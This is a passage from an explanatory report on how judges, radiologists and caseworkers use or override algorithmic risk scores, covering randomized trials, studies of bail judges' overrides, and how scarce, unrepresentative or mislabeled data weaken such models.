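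This second explanation also affects what a "correct" decision means in the 2025 analysis. Cash bail counts as correct for anyone who would have been arrested after a signature bond, even if he pays the bail and is arrested anyway. In the first year's data, 53 of the 238 defendants given cash bail without the printout were arrested for a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their method considers only what would happen after a signature bond. Judging whether cash bail helped would require knowing what would happen to the same person under each type of bail, and estimating that takes stronger assumptions.

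The null result therefore applies to one short formula, one local table of recommendations and one county's commissioners. It makes a large improvement in outcomes from this printout unlikely, but it does not show that a more accurate tool would also fail to improve them, or that judges outperform models in general. Dane County began printing the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody on 3 January 2020, seven months before the interim report.

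### Mammography screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, tested AI in reading mammograms, a task with a clearer right answer. In 2021 and 2022 it randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to one of two reading methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read every image. In the other, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each image a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

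Lång's team published the results on detection and workload in 2025 and those on *interval cancers* in 2026. Doctors diagnose interval cancers between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening, so they include the cancers that screening missed.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
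| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. The lower rate of interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that the rate was not appreciably higher, and it did. The interval cancer result matters because finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better check on what the radiologists missed.

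MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether humans and AI together outperform either alone. It also can't separate the effect of the AI's marks on the images from the effect of sending the riskiest images to a second reader.

### Child protection workers and a risk score

*Better Together?* (2025) reports an experiment that Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran in an American child protection agency. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a team of workers discusses the report and decides whether to investigate the family. For randomly selected reports, the team also saw a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of later being removed from home, calculated from administrative records.

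Hospital treatment for child injuries fell by roughly 30 percent when workers had the score, but not because they followed it more closely. Grimon and Mills suggest, partly from the teams' discussion notes, that the score summarized the family's history, so workers could concentrate on the contents of the report, such as the details of the allegation.

If that is right, the workers added information that the score lacked, as Amin and colleagues' theory would recommend. It would also mean that the rate of agreement with a tool can be a poor measure of its value. But the explanation came after the result, and the experiment did not test it separately. Serious injuries are also rare, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger than 30 percent.

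### Differences between the three trials

The trials differ in country, profession, tool and outcome, and none varied these features one at a time. Any explanation of why two found benefits and one did not is therefore only suggestive.

One possible explanation is that the tools differ in accuracy. Transpara analyzes the image itself and is good at ranking mammograms by risk, whereas the PSA's scores barely separated defendants who missed court from those who did not, so even a judge who weighed them perfectly would have gained little. Accuracy alone is unlikely to be enough, though, because the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had an accurate model and did not improve on average.

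The division of labor differed too. In MASAI the AI determined how many radiologists read each image, which saved work regardless of how well a radiologist weighed the score. In Dane County the judge had the same task as before, plus a printout to read. Courts could copy part of MASAI's design without using a model to decide bail. For instance, they could use a score to choose which defendants get a longer hearing or a second judge's review. None of the three trials tested this.

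The tools also gave people different amounts of new information. A mark on a mammogram can direct a radiologist to a spot she had overlooked. The PSA printout mostly restated a criminal record that the judge could often learn about from the prosecutor, though less consistently. The child protection score was also built from past records, so a tool that restates known facts may still help, perhaps by saving workers the time it takes to piece the history together.

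Differences in feedback explain less of the gap between the court and clinic results. Radiologists who call a woman back for further tests usually learn from those tests whether they were right, while judges seldom hear what became of a defendant. But child protection workers are closer to judges in this respect, and their decisions apparently still improved.

Finally, a better decision helps only if it can change the outcome. Doctors can treat a cancer once screening finds it, and investigators can remove a child from danger. If bail influences only 5 percent of defendants, even a perfect score would have had little effect on crime in Dane County. Harvard's Access to Justice Lab, which ran the trial there, is studying whether the same is true elsewhere. Polk and Linn counties in Iowa began using the PSA in 2018. The Arnold foundation, with state and local partners, asked the lab for a randomized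 evaluation in those counties, with two years of enrollment and two years of follow-up.

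## Records of judges and caseworkers overriding a model

The Dane County trial was too small to show whether judges override a risk score well or badly. Court archives hold far more decisions. New York City's file for November 2008 to November 2013, for example, covers 758,027 cases in which a judge decided whether someone would wait for trial in jail. Researchers have used such files to find out whether judges who depart from a model's ranking have information that the model lacks, but they face two obstacles.

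One problem with these records is that they have no outcomes for the people whom judges jailed, which is known as the selective labels problem. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. As a check, they filled in the missing outcomes by assuming first that none of the jailed defendants would have missed court or faced a new arrest, and then that all of them would have. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the city's algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 percent.

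Judges also have aims besides preventing the outcome the model predicts. A judge may expect an 18-year-old to miss a hearing and release him anyway, because she thinks jail would do more harm than a missed hearing. Her decision looks the same in the file as a bad forecast. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) note in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that a judge may also care specifically about violent crime, or about racial inequality in who goes to jail.

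### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Large courts often staff bail hearings by shift, so the judge a defendant gets depends on when and where police arrest him. Within one courtroom and shift, strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants. Economists call this *quasi-random assignment* because it has much the same effect as assigning judges by lot. Researchers can study the defendants whom lenient judges release to learn about similar defendants whom strict judges jail.

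Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants.

| | Released | Missed court | Share of released who missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 700 | 84 | 12% |
| Lenient judge | 900 | 126 | 14% |

The lenient judge released 200 more people and had 42 more missed court dates. If she released everyone the strict judge would have released, plus 200 others, then 21 percent of those others missed court. This gives an estimate for 200 of the 300 people the strict judge jailed. The file has no information on the other 100, whom neither judge would release. The share of all defendants who would miss court is therefore between 12.6 percent, if none of the 100 would, and 22.6 percent, if all of them would. With a stronger assumption, a researcher can extend a straight line through the two judges' rates to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, which gives 15 percent.

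The same data allow a comparison between the strict judge and a model. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 900 releases are all on file. If the model had jailed the 200 of these defendants with the highest scores, 700 would still have been released, as many as the strict judge released. If 66 of the 200 missed court, then only 60 of the remaining 700 did, compared with 84 for the strict judge. The model would have prevented 24 missed court dates without jailing more people.

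All of this depends on the two judges seeing similar defendants, which researchers check by comparing age, charges and criminal history. The judges should also affect outcomes only through whom they release, and not, say, through the conditions they attach. The 21 percent estimate also assumes that the judges agree on who is risky and differ only in how much risk they accept. Angelova and colleagues found that this was false in the city they studied, where rates of missed court dates and new arrests were quite different between judges who released the same share of defendants. The comparison with the model doesn't depend on that assumption.

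### Release decisions in New York City

Kleinberg and colleagues applied this reasoning, among other methods, to the New York file. Their algorithm used gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. In one simulation, letting the algorithm choose whom to release reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime.

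The judges may have had other aims, which the researchers addressed partly by checking other outcomes. In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could fall at the same time. So a judge who cared only about violence, or who was trying to jail fewer Black defendants, would have had no good reason to prefer her own ranking to the algorithm's. Mullainathan, one of the paper's five authors, later said the judges' mistake was releasing many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

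The simulation assumes that the court always follows the algorithm's recommendations, which no real court does. The New York judges had also never seen this algorithm's predictions, so when they decided differently, they were disagreeing with it, not overriding it. A judge who learned that a defendant was in the riskiest tenth might have changed her mind.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asked a narrower question about New York: whether any private information, combined with any reasonable set of priorities, could justify a judge's decisions. If so, his test does not count them as mistakes. For example, take a judge's decisions about Black defendants over 25. Suppose that 35 percent of those she released from the highest-risk tenth missed court and that, judging by more lenient colleagues' releases, at most 20 percent of those she jailed from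 the lowest-risk tenth would have done so.

A judge who predicts risk accurately and applies a consistent limit releases people below that limit and jails those above it. Information only she has may change her decision about any one person, but the average risk must be below the limit among those she releases and above it among those she jails. In this case, her limit would have to be both at least 35 percent and at most 20 percent, which is impossible, so she either misjudged the risks or applied different limits to people within the group.

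The test therefore needs an assumption about which facts may change a judge's limit. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) tried four versions of this assumption. In the strictest, no recorded characteristic could change the limit. In the others, it could vary with race, race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony. They studied the 25 judges who heard the most cases, each with at least 5,000. After a correction for running the test many times, between 20 and 32 percent of these judges failed it, depending on the version. The lower figure, often quoted as "at least 20 percent" of New York judges, represents five of the 25 judges studied.

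Five is a minimum, because a judge can make many mistakes and still pass the test. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64 percent of the 25 judges failed. But if judges are more lenient for a reason that isn't in the file, such as the defendant being married, the test may wrongly count that leniency as a mistake.

Every judge who failed did so most clearly on defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk. All 25 judges passed in the middle three-fifths. The judges who failed treated low-risk and high-risk defendants more alike than the recorded facts justified.

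This pattern affects what a court would gain from replacing its judges with a statistical rule. Rambachan and Ludwig compared judges with such a rule under many assumptions about how bad it is to jail someone who would have come to court. For the judges who made mistakes, letting the rule make every decision brought no gain or made things worse over a wide middle range of these assumptions (0.3 to 0.8 on their scale), at least in the worst case the data allow. This is probably because a rule based on recorded facts discards whatever else the judges know about defendants in the middle. Rambachan found that replacing the judges only where they make systematic mistakes did better than leaving all decisions to them.

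These results describe a system that no longer exists in the same form. In 2019 New York greatly restricted when judges may set bail.

### The overrides of 62 bail judges

In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges did see an algorithm's advice. The data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The tool was a points table that the city had developed and tested on its own defendants. It scored each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of new criminal activity from 1 to 6. It recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for new criminal activity, who made up about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

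Two features of this court make its judges' overrides easier to evaluate than most. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, so other aims should matter less. They also generally decided before the hearing, from a written report. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never there, so the report contained most of what a judge knew when she decided.

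A judge may depart from a tool because she is more lenient than its designers, which is a matter of policy, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

1. Find the share of defendants the judge released, and the share of those who missed court or faced a new arrest. This second figure is her *misconduct rate*.
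2. Find the score cut-off at which the algorithm would have released the same share.
3. Estimate the misconduct rate of everyone below that cut-off, including those whom judges jailed. To do this, plot all 62 judges' release and misconduct rates for this group, and extend the line to a judge who releases everyone, as in the example above.
4. Subtract the algorithm's rate from the judge's.

The difference is zero for a judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking and only wants to release more people. A positive difference means her departures from the ranking made the decisions worse.

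The misconduct rate among people the judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, an increase of about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same two figures in the 2025 journal version. In the working paper, an estimated 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

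The finding that most judges did worse than chance is strange, and it is much less certain than the finding that most did worse than the algorithm. If the city had released everyone, the estimated misconduct rate would have been 14.7 percent. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and the rate among those people was 15.9 percent. These figures imply a rate of only about 9 percent for the people in jail, which would mean that the judges jailed the safer defendants. But the 14.7 percent estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. When all of that uncertainty falls on the 17 percent who were jailed, their rate could be as high as 20 percent. The 69 percent estimate is similarly rough, with a 95 percent interval from about 41 to 97 percent.

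Releasing everyone would have lowered the rate of offenses and missed court dates per person released, but by the same figures, the total number would have risen from about 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants.

The main result held up under many checks. Angelova and colleagues tried other ways of extending the line, counted only missed court dates or only violent crime, and weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Under that weighting, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also split defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74 percent of judges did worse in every group.

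A better algorithm would have been only slightly harder for the judges to beat. The type that Kleinberg and colleagues used had a misconduct rate 0.4 percentage points lower than the city's points table, and 95 percent of the judges did worse than it. This fits the mixed evidence that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. The inputs are mostly a few facts about age and criminal history, so a more complex model may not predict much better.

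In Dane County, by contrast, the tool's recommendations produced more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. The two results are compatible because Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county had set them, which were harsher than the judges' decisions, while Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as each judge did. The Dane County judges also held hearings, which could give them additional information.

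The study's main limitation is its size. It covers 62 judges in one city, so the 10 percent who did better than the algorithm are only about six people. The margin of error on that share is about 12 points either way, so it could be close to zero or more than a fifth. Many judges also heard too few cases to estimate their individual performance reliably. The researchers can therefore say that some judges overrode the algorithm well, but can't say with confidence which ones.

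Even so, luck explains only part of the differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. For each additional point by which a judge's earlier cases predicted she would underperform the algorithm, she underperformed it by another 0.69 points on average in her later cases.

### What the better judges did differently

To compare good and bad overriders, the researchers divided the judges into two groups. The "high-skill" group includes every judge whose chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent, even one with an 85 percent chance, so it is not the same as the 10 percent. As a group, these judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the others' was 3.5 points higher. Those averages match the overall 2.4 points only if the high-skill group handled about a fifth of the cases.

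The two groups treated the facts used by the algorithm almost identically. They overrode it equally often, at the same levels of risk and for defendants with similar records. Both were 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than would be expected from the score alone. They differed in how they used facts in the report that were not part of the algorithm.

| Fact in the report | How well it predicted misconduct | Weaker judges, compared with the better group |
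|---|---|---|
| Out-of-state address | Not especially well | Much less likely to release |
| No telephone number | Not especially well | Much less likely to release |
| Charge of violence against an adult | Well | Much more likely to release |
| Aggravating factor noted by a pretrial officer | Well | Much more likely to release |

An aggravating factor might be a threat to a witness, or evidence of mental illness that could lead the defendant to harm someone. A judge may find an out-of-state address just as worrying because the defendant could leave town. Both groups used private information, but the weaker judges gave too much weight to unimportant facts and too little to important ones. The evidence for the middle column is thin, because the working paper describes how predictive these facts were without reporting the numbers.

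These facts also explain only a small part of the difference in results. The researchers modeled each group's habits using everything they could code from the reports. The weaker judges trailed the algorithm by 3.5 points, and their habits accounted for about 1 of those points. Most of the rest came from decisions that their habits didn't predict, which suggests that these judges were inconsistent. The better judges outperformed the model of their habits, so they were probably using useful information that the researchers had not coded, perhaps a detailed description of the charges.

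A natural experiment shows one source of inconsistency. Sometimes police arrested a defendant for homicide or another serious violent felony while he was on pretrial release. The judge who heard his new case was usually not the one who had released him, and the arrest was almost irrelevant to the next defendants' cases. Yet over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate dropped by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate stayed the same. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

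For defendants at the same level of risk, weaker judges were also 9.9 percentage points more likely to set money bail. Setting bail requires a guess about what the defendant can afford, and the report had no information on his finances. Better judges more often released people with conditions, such as supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

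Neither experience, party, gender, race nor a law degree predicted which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only significant result among eight characteristics and could easily be a coincidence.

### Blame, mercy and quiet adjustments

Some overrides have little to do with prediction. Part of the rise in lenient decisions after Kentucky's 2011 law might have come from judges who began looking at the scores only because the law now required it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of the recommendations from that of the scores by examining the boundary between the low and moderate bands, where the risk label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Any jump in bail decisions at that point shows judges responding to the label.

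The jump existed before the law, and Albright calculates from it that judges had been using the labels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent, she attributes a 30 to 40 percent rise in lenient decisions near the high-risk cut-off to the recommendation alone. The higher figure of 50 percent that McKay reported is Albright's unadjusted estimate for all low-risk and moderate-risk cases.

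She also looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a score to see that such a person is low-risk, so the label could not have added much information. The rate of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

These results fit Albright's explanation that judges could now share the blame for a mistake. She did not observe judges' motives, but if recommendations worked only by improving predictions, they would have changed nothing in a court that already had the scores. If she is right, many Kentucky judges had been setting bail for people they already considered safe, only to protect themselves. Before the law, a researcher would have counted those decisions as disagreements with the tool and might have looked for private information behind them.

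Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Judges who saw a risk score gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges systematically departed from the score to be lenient with young defendants, whose age raises their scores because young people reoffend more often. Courts have long regarded the young as less to blame. These would be bad overrides by the measure that Angelova and colleagues use for bail, but a sentencing judge may legitimately consider blame as well as risk.

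Some human adjustments never appear in the records as overrides. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Pretrial officers calculate the risk score before the judge sees it. In Virginia, they may formally override its recommendation if they give the court a written reason, but many told Riley that they also influence the result in other ways, sometimes without leaving any record.

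A defendant in Virginia is scored as employed if he works at least 20 hours a week. One officer told Riley that he didn't care whether the job was on the books, because he thought the question was meant to show whether the person's time had some structure. Another officer might score the same man as unemployed. When a researcher compares judges with "the algorithm alone", the algorithm's score may therefore already contain an officer's opinion. Some defendants get no score because jail staff, to save themselves trouble, falsely report that they declined the interview, and judges may assume that a defendant without a score refused to cooperate.

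Riley also reads the earlier research as suggesting that judges' overrides more often help white defendants and hurt Black and Latino ones. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, however, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm did among defendants with the same chance of misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

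### Caseworkers who caught the model's mistakes

Riley notes that overrides may have improved accuracy and reduced racial disparities in child protection. Two studies of a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offer some evidence of this. Before deciding whether the county should investigate a report, a hotline worker sees a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to estimate how likely the child is to end up in foster care.

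For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display wrong scores for some children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compares the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They had not seen the correct score, so they must have noticed that the displayed one didn't fit what they knew about the family.

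Here the workers overrode the tool as Meehl's observer does in the broken-leg case. But a score that is wrong because of a software fault is easier to spot than one that is wrong because the future is hard to predict. A worker with the family's history in front of her can see that a very low score makes no sense, but she may still be no better than a properly working tool at telling which of two troubled families is more dangerous.

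Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions at the hotline in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points with workers deciding, but would have been 20 points if the county had followed the tool alone. In interviews, workers said they considered the family's whole situation and made allowances for what the tool couldn't take into account. The effect on accuracy was less clear. The smaller gap could mean that workers spared Black families needless investigations, or that they missed children in danger.

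### When an override is likely to help

An override is most justified when the score leaves out a relevant fact. In the mid-Atlantic city, a judge could easily have been alarmed by both a pretrial officer's note about a threat to a witness and an out-of-state address, but only the threat was such a fact. Judges get too little feedback to work out which facts predict misconduct. A court could calculate this from its files, at least for released defendants, and print the result in the report.

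An error in the score is another good reason to override it. The Allegheny workers could detect such errors because they could see information about the family as well as the score. A judge who sees only "moderate risk" can't tell that the tool has counted someone else's missed court date.

Overrides deserve more suspicion when a defendant's predicted risk is very high or very low. In New York, all the mistakes that Rambachan and Ludwig could prove involved such defendants. A court might require a written reason for overrides in those cases only. Banning overrides outright would be harder to defend. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the better judges overrode the algorithm as often as the weaker ones at every level of risk, so a ban would have stopped their good overrides too.

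A judge's reason for overriding the model should also concern the defendant in the case, rather than a violent crime by somebody else or the judge's fear of blame. Albright's results suggest that a court can reduce that fear by changing what it recommends, without improving the prediction. But a bad recommendation would also shield judges from blame. She cites David Hausman's study of US immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the agency stopped its tool from recommending release, although the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time.

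Whether an override helps depends heavily on who makes it. A court that could identify its best judges might give them more freedom to override than the rest. But in the 62-judge study, most estimates for individual judges were too rough for this, even with more than three years of records.

All these conditions treat a good decision as one that predicts a single outcome correctly, but critics can fairly object that justice involves more than that. Comparing judges and algorithms at the same release rate treats every release as equally valuable. Suppose a judge releases a mother of three instead of a single man with a slightly lower risk score. The misconduct rate among the people the judge releases goes up a little and the judge looks less skilled, although the decision may have prevented far more harm than it caused. Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in the city they studied does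 not allow judges to weigh such things, and that their results barely change when they analyze defendants of one race, age group or education level at a time. They did not repeat the analysis for parents or for people with jobs.

Their reply is reasonable for bail in that city, but it would not work for sentencing in Virginia or for a decision to investigate a family. It also doesn't address how a court treats the people who come before it. Most of the defendants in the study appeared on a screen for a few minutes, after the judge had made up her mind. Following the algorithm might have lowered the misconduct rate, but it would not have given them more chance to speak.

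## How few or unrepresentative cases weaken a model and its test

Few courts have as many cases to study as New York, with its 758,027 bail cases. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, point out that law varies so much between jurisdictions that each offers little data for training a model on its judgments. But "not enough data" can mean four different problems, and collecting more cases of the same kind solves only two.

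| Problem | Example | Effect of more cases of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training cases | A court has 150 past rulings on an issue | The model improves |
| Training cases unlike the new ones | A rural county adopts a tool trained in a city | Little improvement |
| Labels that record the wrong thing | The file counts traffic stops as new crimes | The model predicts the wrong thing more precisely |
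| Too few test cases | Researchers compare a judge and a model on 100 cases | The comparison becomes clearer |

### Too few cases to train on

Ordinary linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. It estimates the weights from past cases, so chance patterns in those cases distort them. The extra error this causes in predictions for new cases is called *estimation error*.

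*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) analyzes how much squared error is added by estimating a linear model's weights from a limited number of past cases. This excess is roughly σ²*d*/*n*, where σ² is the squared error that would remain even with the best possible weights, *d* is the number of weights and *n* is the number of past cases. If the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero and the true relationship is linear, the average excess is exactly σ²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1). The table gives this excess as a percentage of σ².

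| Past cases | 10 weights | 50 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 556% |
| 100 | 11% | 102% |
| 500 | 2% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 1% |

A rule with fixed weights has no estimation error, because its weights aren't estimated from the data. The weights are somewhat wrong, but they don't get worse when cases are scarce. Suppose the wrong weights add 5 percent of σ² to the rule's mean squared error. A regression with 10 weights then needs more than 211 past cases to do better.

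In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed how well such rules can work. He put all the inputs on the same scale, ensured that a higher value of each pointed toward the outcome, and gave them equal weights. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes in three of his examples. The regression figures come from cases not used to fit the weights.

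| Prediction | Cases | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students | 90 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 111 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression did best with 861 patients and 11 inputs, or 78 patients per input. In the grades example, with nine students per input, equal weights did slightly better, though chance could explain such a small gap. Dawes concluded that regression may need 15 to 20 cases per input to outperform equal weights. The human figure for faculty ratings is rough because it covers only 23 of the 111 students.

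Courts already use rules of this kind, such as Kentucky's points table and the PSA, which both add up a few whole numbers. Even with plenty of data, a more complex model may do only slightly better, as in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied.

A flexible model can learn, for example, that a missed court date matters more for a 40-year-old than for a 19-year-old. But it has to learn this from the few defendants who have each combination of age and record, so it usually needs more cases than a points table. *Ridge regression* is one compromise between the two. It learns its weights from the data but pulls them toward zero, which adds a small bias and reduces estimation error.

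### What an expert does not have to learn from cases

Equal weights work only if someone has chosen sensible inputs and knows whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes argued that experts are good at choosing inputs and judging their direction, but bad at combining them. He cited a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the individual features they had recorded did.

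Lawyers also know rules that a model would have to work out from examples. Suppose a state gives people three years to sue over an injury, but the clock doesn't start for children until they turn 18. In a file of 500 past claims, ten were filed after three years, and one of those ten was a child's. A model trained on this file has one example of the exception, but a lawyer can learn it by reading the statute. She can also apply a new statute on the day it takes effect, when there are no past cases under it.

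Knowledge of causes can help in the same way. If the only bus to the courthouse stops running, a judge can expect more missed hearings before they appear in the data. She may still misjudge how many more there will be.

This advantage is much smaller when experts predict what a person will do, because no legal doctrine determines who will commit another crime. Dawes wrote in 1979 that he could find no study in which clinical judgment outperformed a statistical rule when both used the same recorded information. An expert with few examples is therefore more likely to outperform a model at judging whether a claim is too late than at predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested.

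A language model weakens the expert's advantage on legal rules because its developer has trained it on a vast amount of text, which can include statutes, textbooks and judgments. Because of this *pretraining*, it may need few or no local examples, and a court can give it the text of a new statute along with the question. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues noted that chatbots did not necessarily outperform models trained specifically on legal data, and argued that a chatbot has little to draw on when a case combines new facts with new judicial decisions. They were writing about the models of 2023, so their objections may not hold for current ones. But a model cannot learn from general text how often defendants in a particular county miss court unless somebody has published the figure.

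Courts can also pool their data. If ten courts each have 200 cases, a regression with 10 weights has an excess error of 5.3 percent of σ² when fitted to one court's cases and 0.5 percent when fitted to all 2,000. Pooling helps a court if its differences from the other courts add less error than the 4.8 percentage points that pooling removes.

Another option is to give the model a narrower task. Kapoor and colleagues describe a simple tool at the US Social Security Administration that looks for specific faults in draft decisions, such as failing to address one of the applicant's medical claims. Because the tool checks for only a few faults, it is easier to collect enough examples of each.

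### Training cases unlike the new ones

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on. A large training set does not prevent it. Kapoor and colleagues report that the PSA's developers used 1.5 million cases from across the United States, but that violent reoffending was ten times rarer in Cook County, Illinois, than in those cases. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* (2019) found that 99 percent of the Cook County defendants whom the PSA flagged as high risk for pretrial violence did not go on to reoffend. Those defendants may still have had a higher risk than the rest, but a judge who took "high risk" literally would have been badly misled.

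Sometimes the mix of cases changes while the link between characteristics and outcomes stays the same. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, and they can correct for it by giving more weight to the training cases that resemble the new ones. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, describe the standard method. A training case with characteristics *x* gets the weight

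*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is how common those characteristics are among the new cases and *q*(*x*) is how common they are in the training data. The model then minimizes the weighted average of its errors.

This correction makes the model depend heavily on the cases with large weights. The *effective sample size* estimates how many ordinary cases from the target group would be equally informative:

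effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose a county wants to use a tool trained on 5,000 defendants, nearly all from a city.

| | Training cases | Share of training cases | Share of the county's cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City residents | 4,800 | 96% | 20% | 0.21 |
| Rural residents | 200 | 4% | 80% | 20 |

The weights add up to 5,000 and their squares to about 80,200, so the effective sample size is 5,000² / 80,200, or about 312. For a regression with 50 coefficients, the excess error would be about 19 percent of σ², rather than the 1 percent that 5,000 cases from the county would give.

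Maia Polo and Vicente prove that correcting for more characteristics never raises the effective sample size. Suppose drug charges make up 20 percent of the training cases but 50 percent of the county's cases, among both city and rural residents. Correcting for this too would reduce the effective sample size from 312 to about 200. Maia Polo and Vicente recommend using fewer characteristics, but if a court drops one that affects the outcome, the weights no longer correct for it.

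The effective sample size is also only an approximation. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares three artificial shifts with the same effective sample size. The true variance of the results matched the approximation in one, was 12 percent higher in another and 27 percent lower in the third.

Reweighting fails altogether if the target group is absent from the training data. If the city file has no rural residents, *q*(*x*) is zero for them and there are no cases to weight more heavily. Bail files have this gap even for local defendants, because they contain no outcomes for the kind of defendant every judge jails. A court that calculates weights only for the cases it has may not notice that a group is missing.

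Reweighting also fails if the law changes. Suppose a court has 5,000 eviction cases from a time when landlords could evict tenants who were two months behind on rent, and a new statute raises the limit to three months. The tenants are the same kind of people as before, so every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is the full 5,000. Yet the model will wrongly predict eviction for tenants who are between two and three months behind. Reweighting corrects only for changes in the mix of tenants, so it does not fix this error. The court can discard the old cases, but then it has too few to train on. According to Kapoor and colleagues, new judges and new precedents also change how courts decide over time.

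### Labels that record the wrong thing

A model learns to predict whatever outcome its data record. *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019), a critical submission to the Illinois Supreme Court, cites the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool as an example. According to a 2012 report, the tool counted any new criminal filing as a risk to "public safety", including filings for traffic stops and violations of city ordinances.

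Suppose that 30 percent of one group of defendants have a new filing, mostly for driving without a license, and 2 percent are charged with violence. In another group, 15 percent have a new filing and 5 percent are charged with violence. A model trained on all filings will rate the first group as more dangerous. More data will make it more confident in that rating, and it will pass a test that uses the same label. A judge who worries more about the second group will look like the worse forecaster, although she is right about violence.

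One remedy is to train only on violent charges, but these are rare. If 2 percent of 1,000 released defendants face one, the model has 20 examples of such charges to learn from instead of several hundred examples of any charge. A court may therefore have to choose between a poor label with many examples and a better one with few.

### Too few cases to test on

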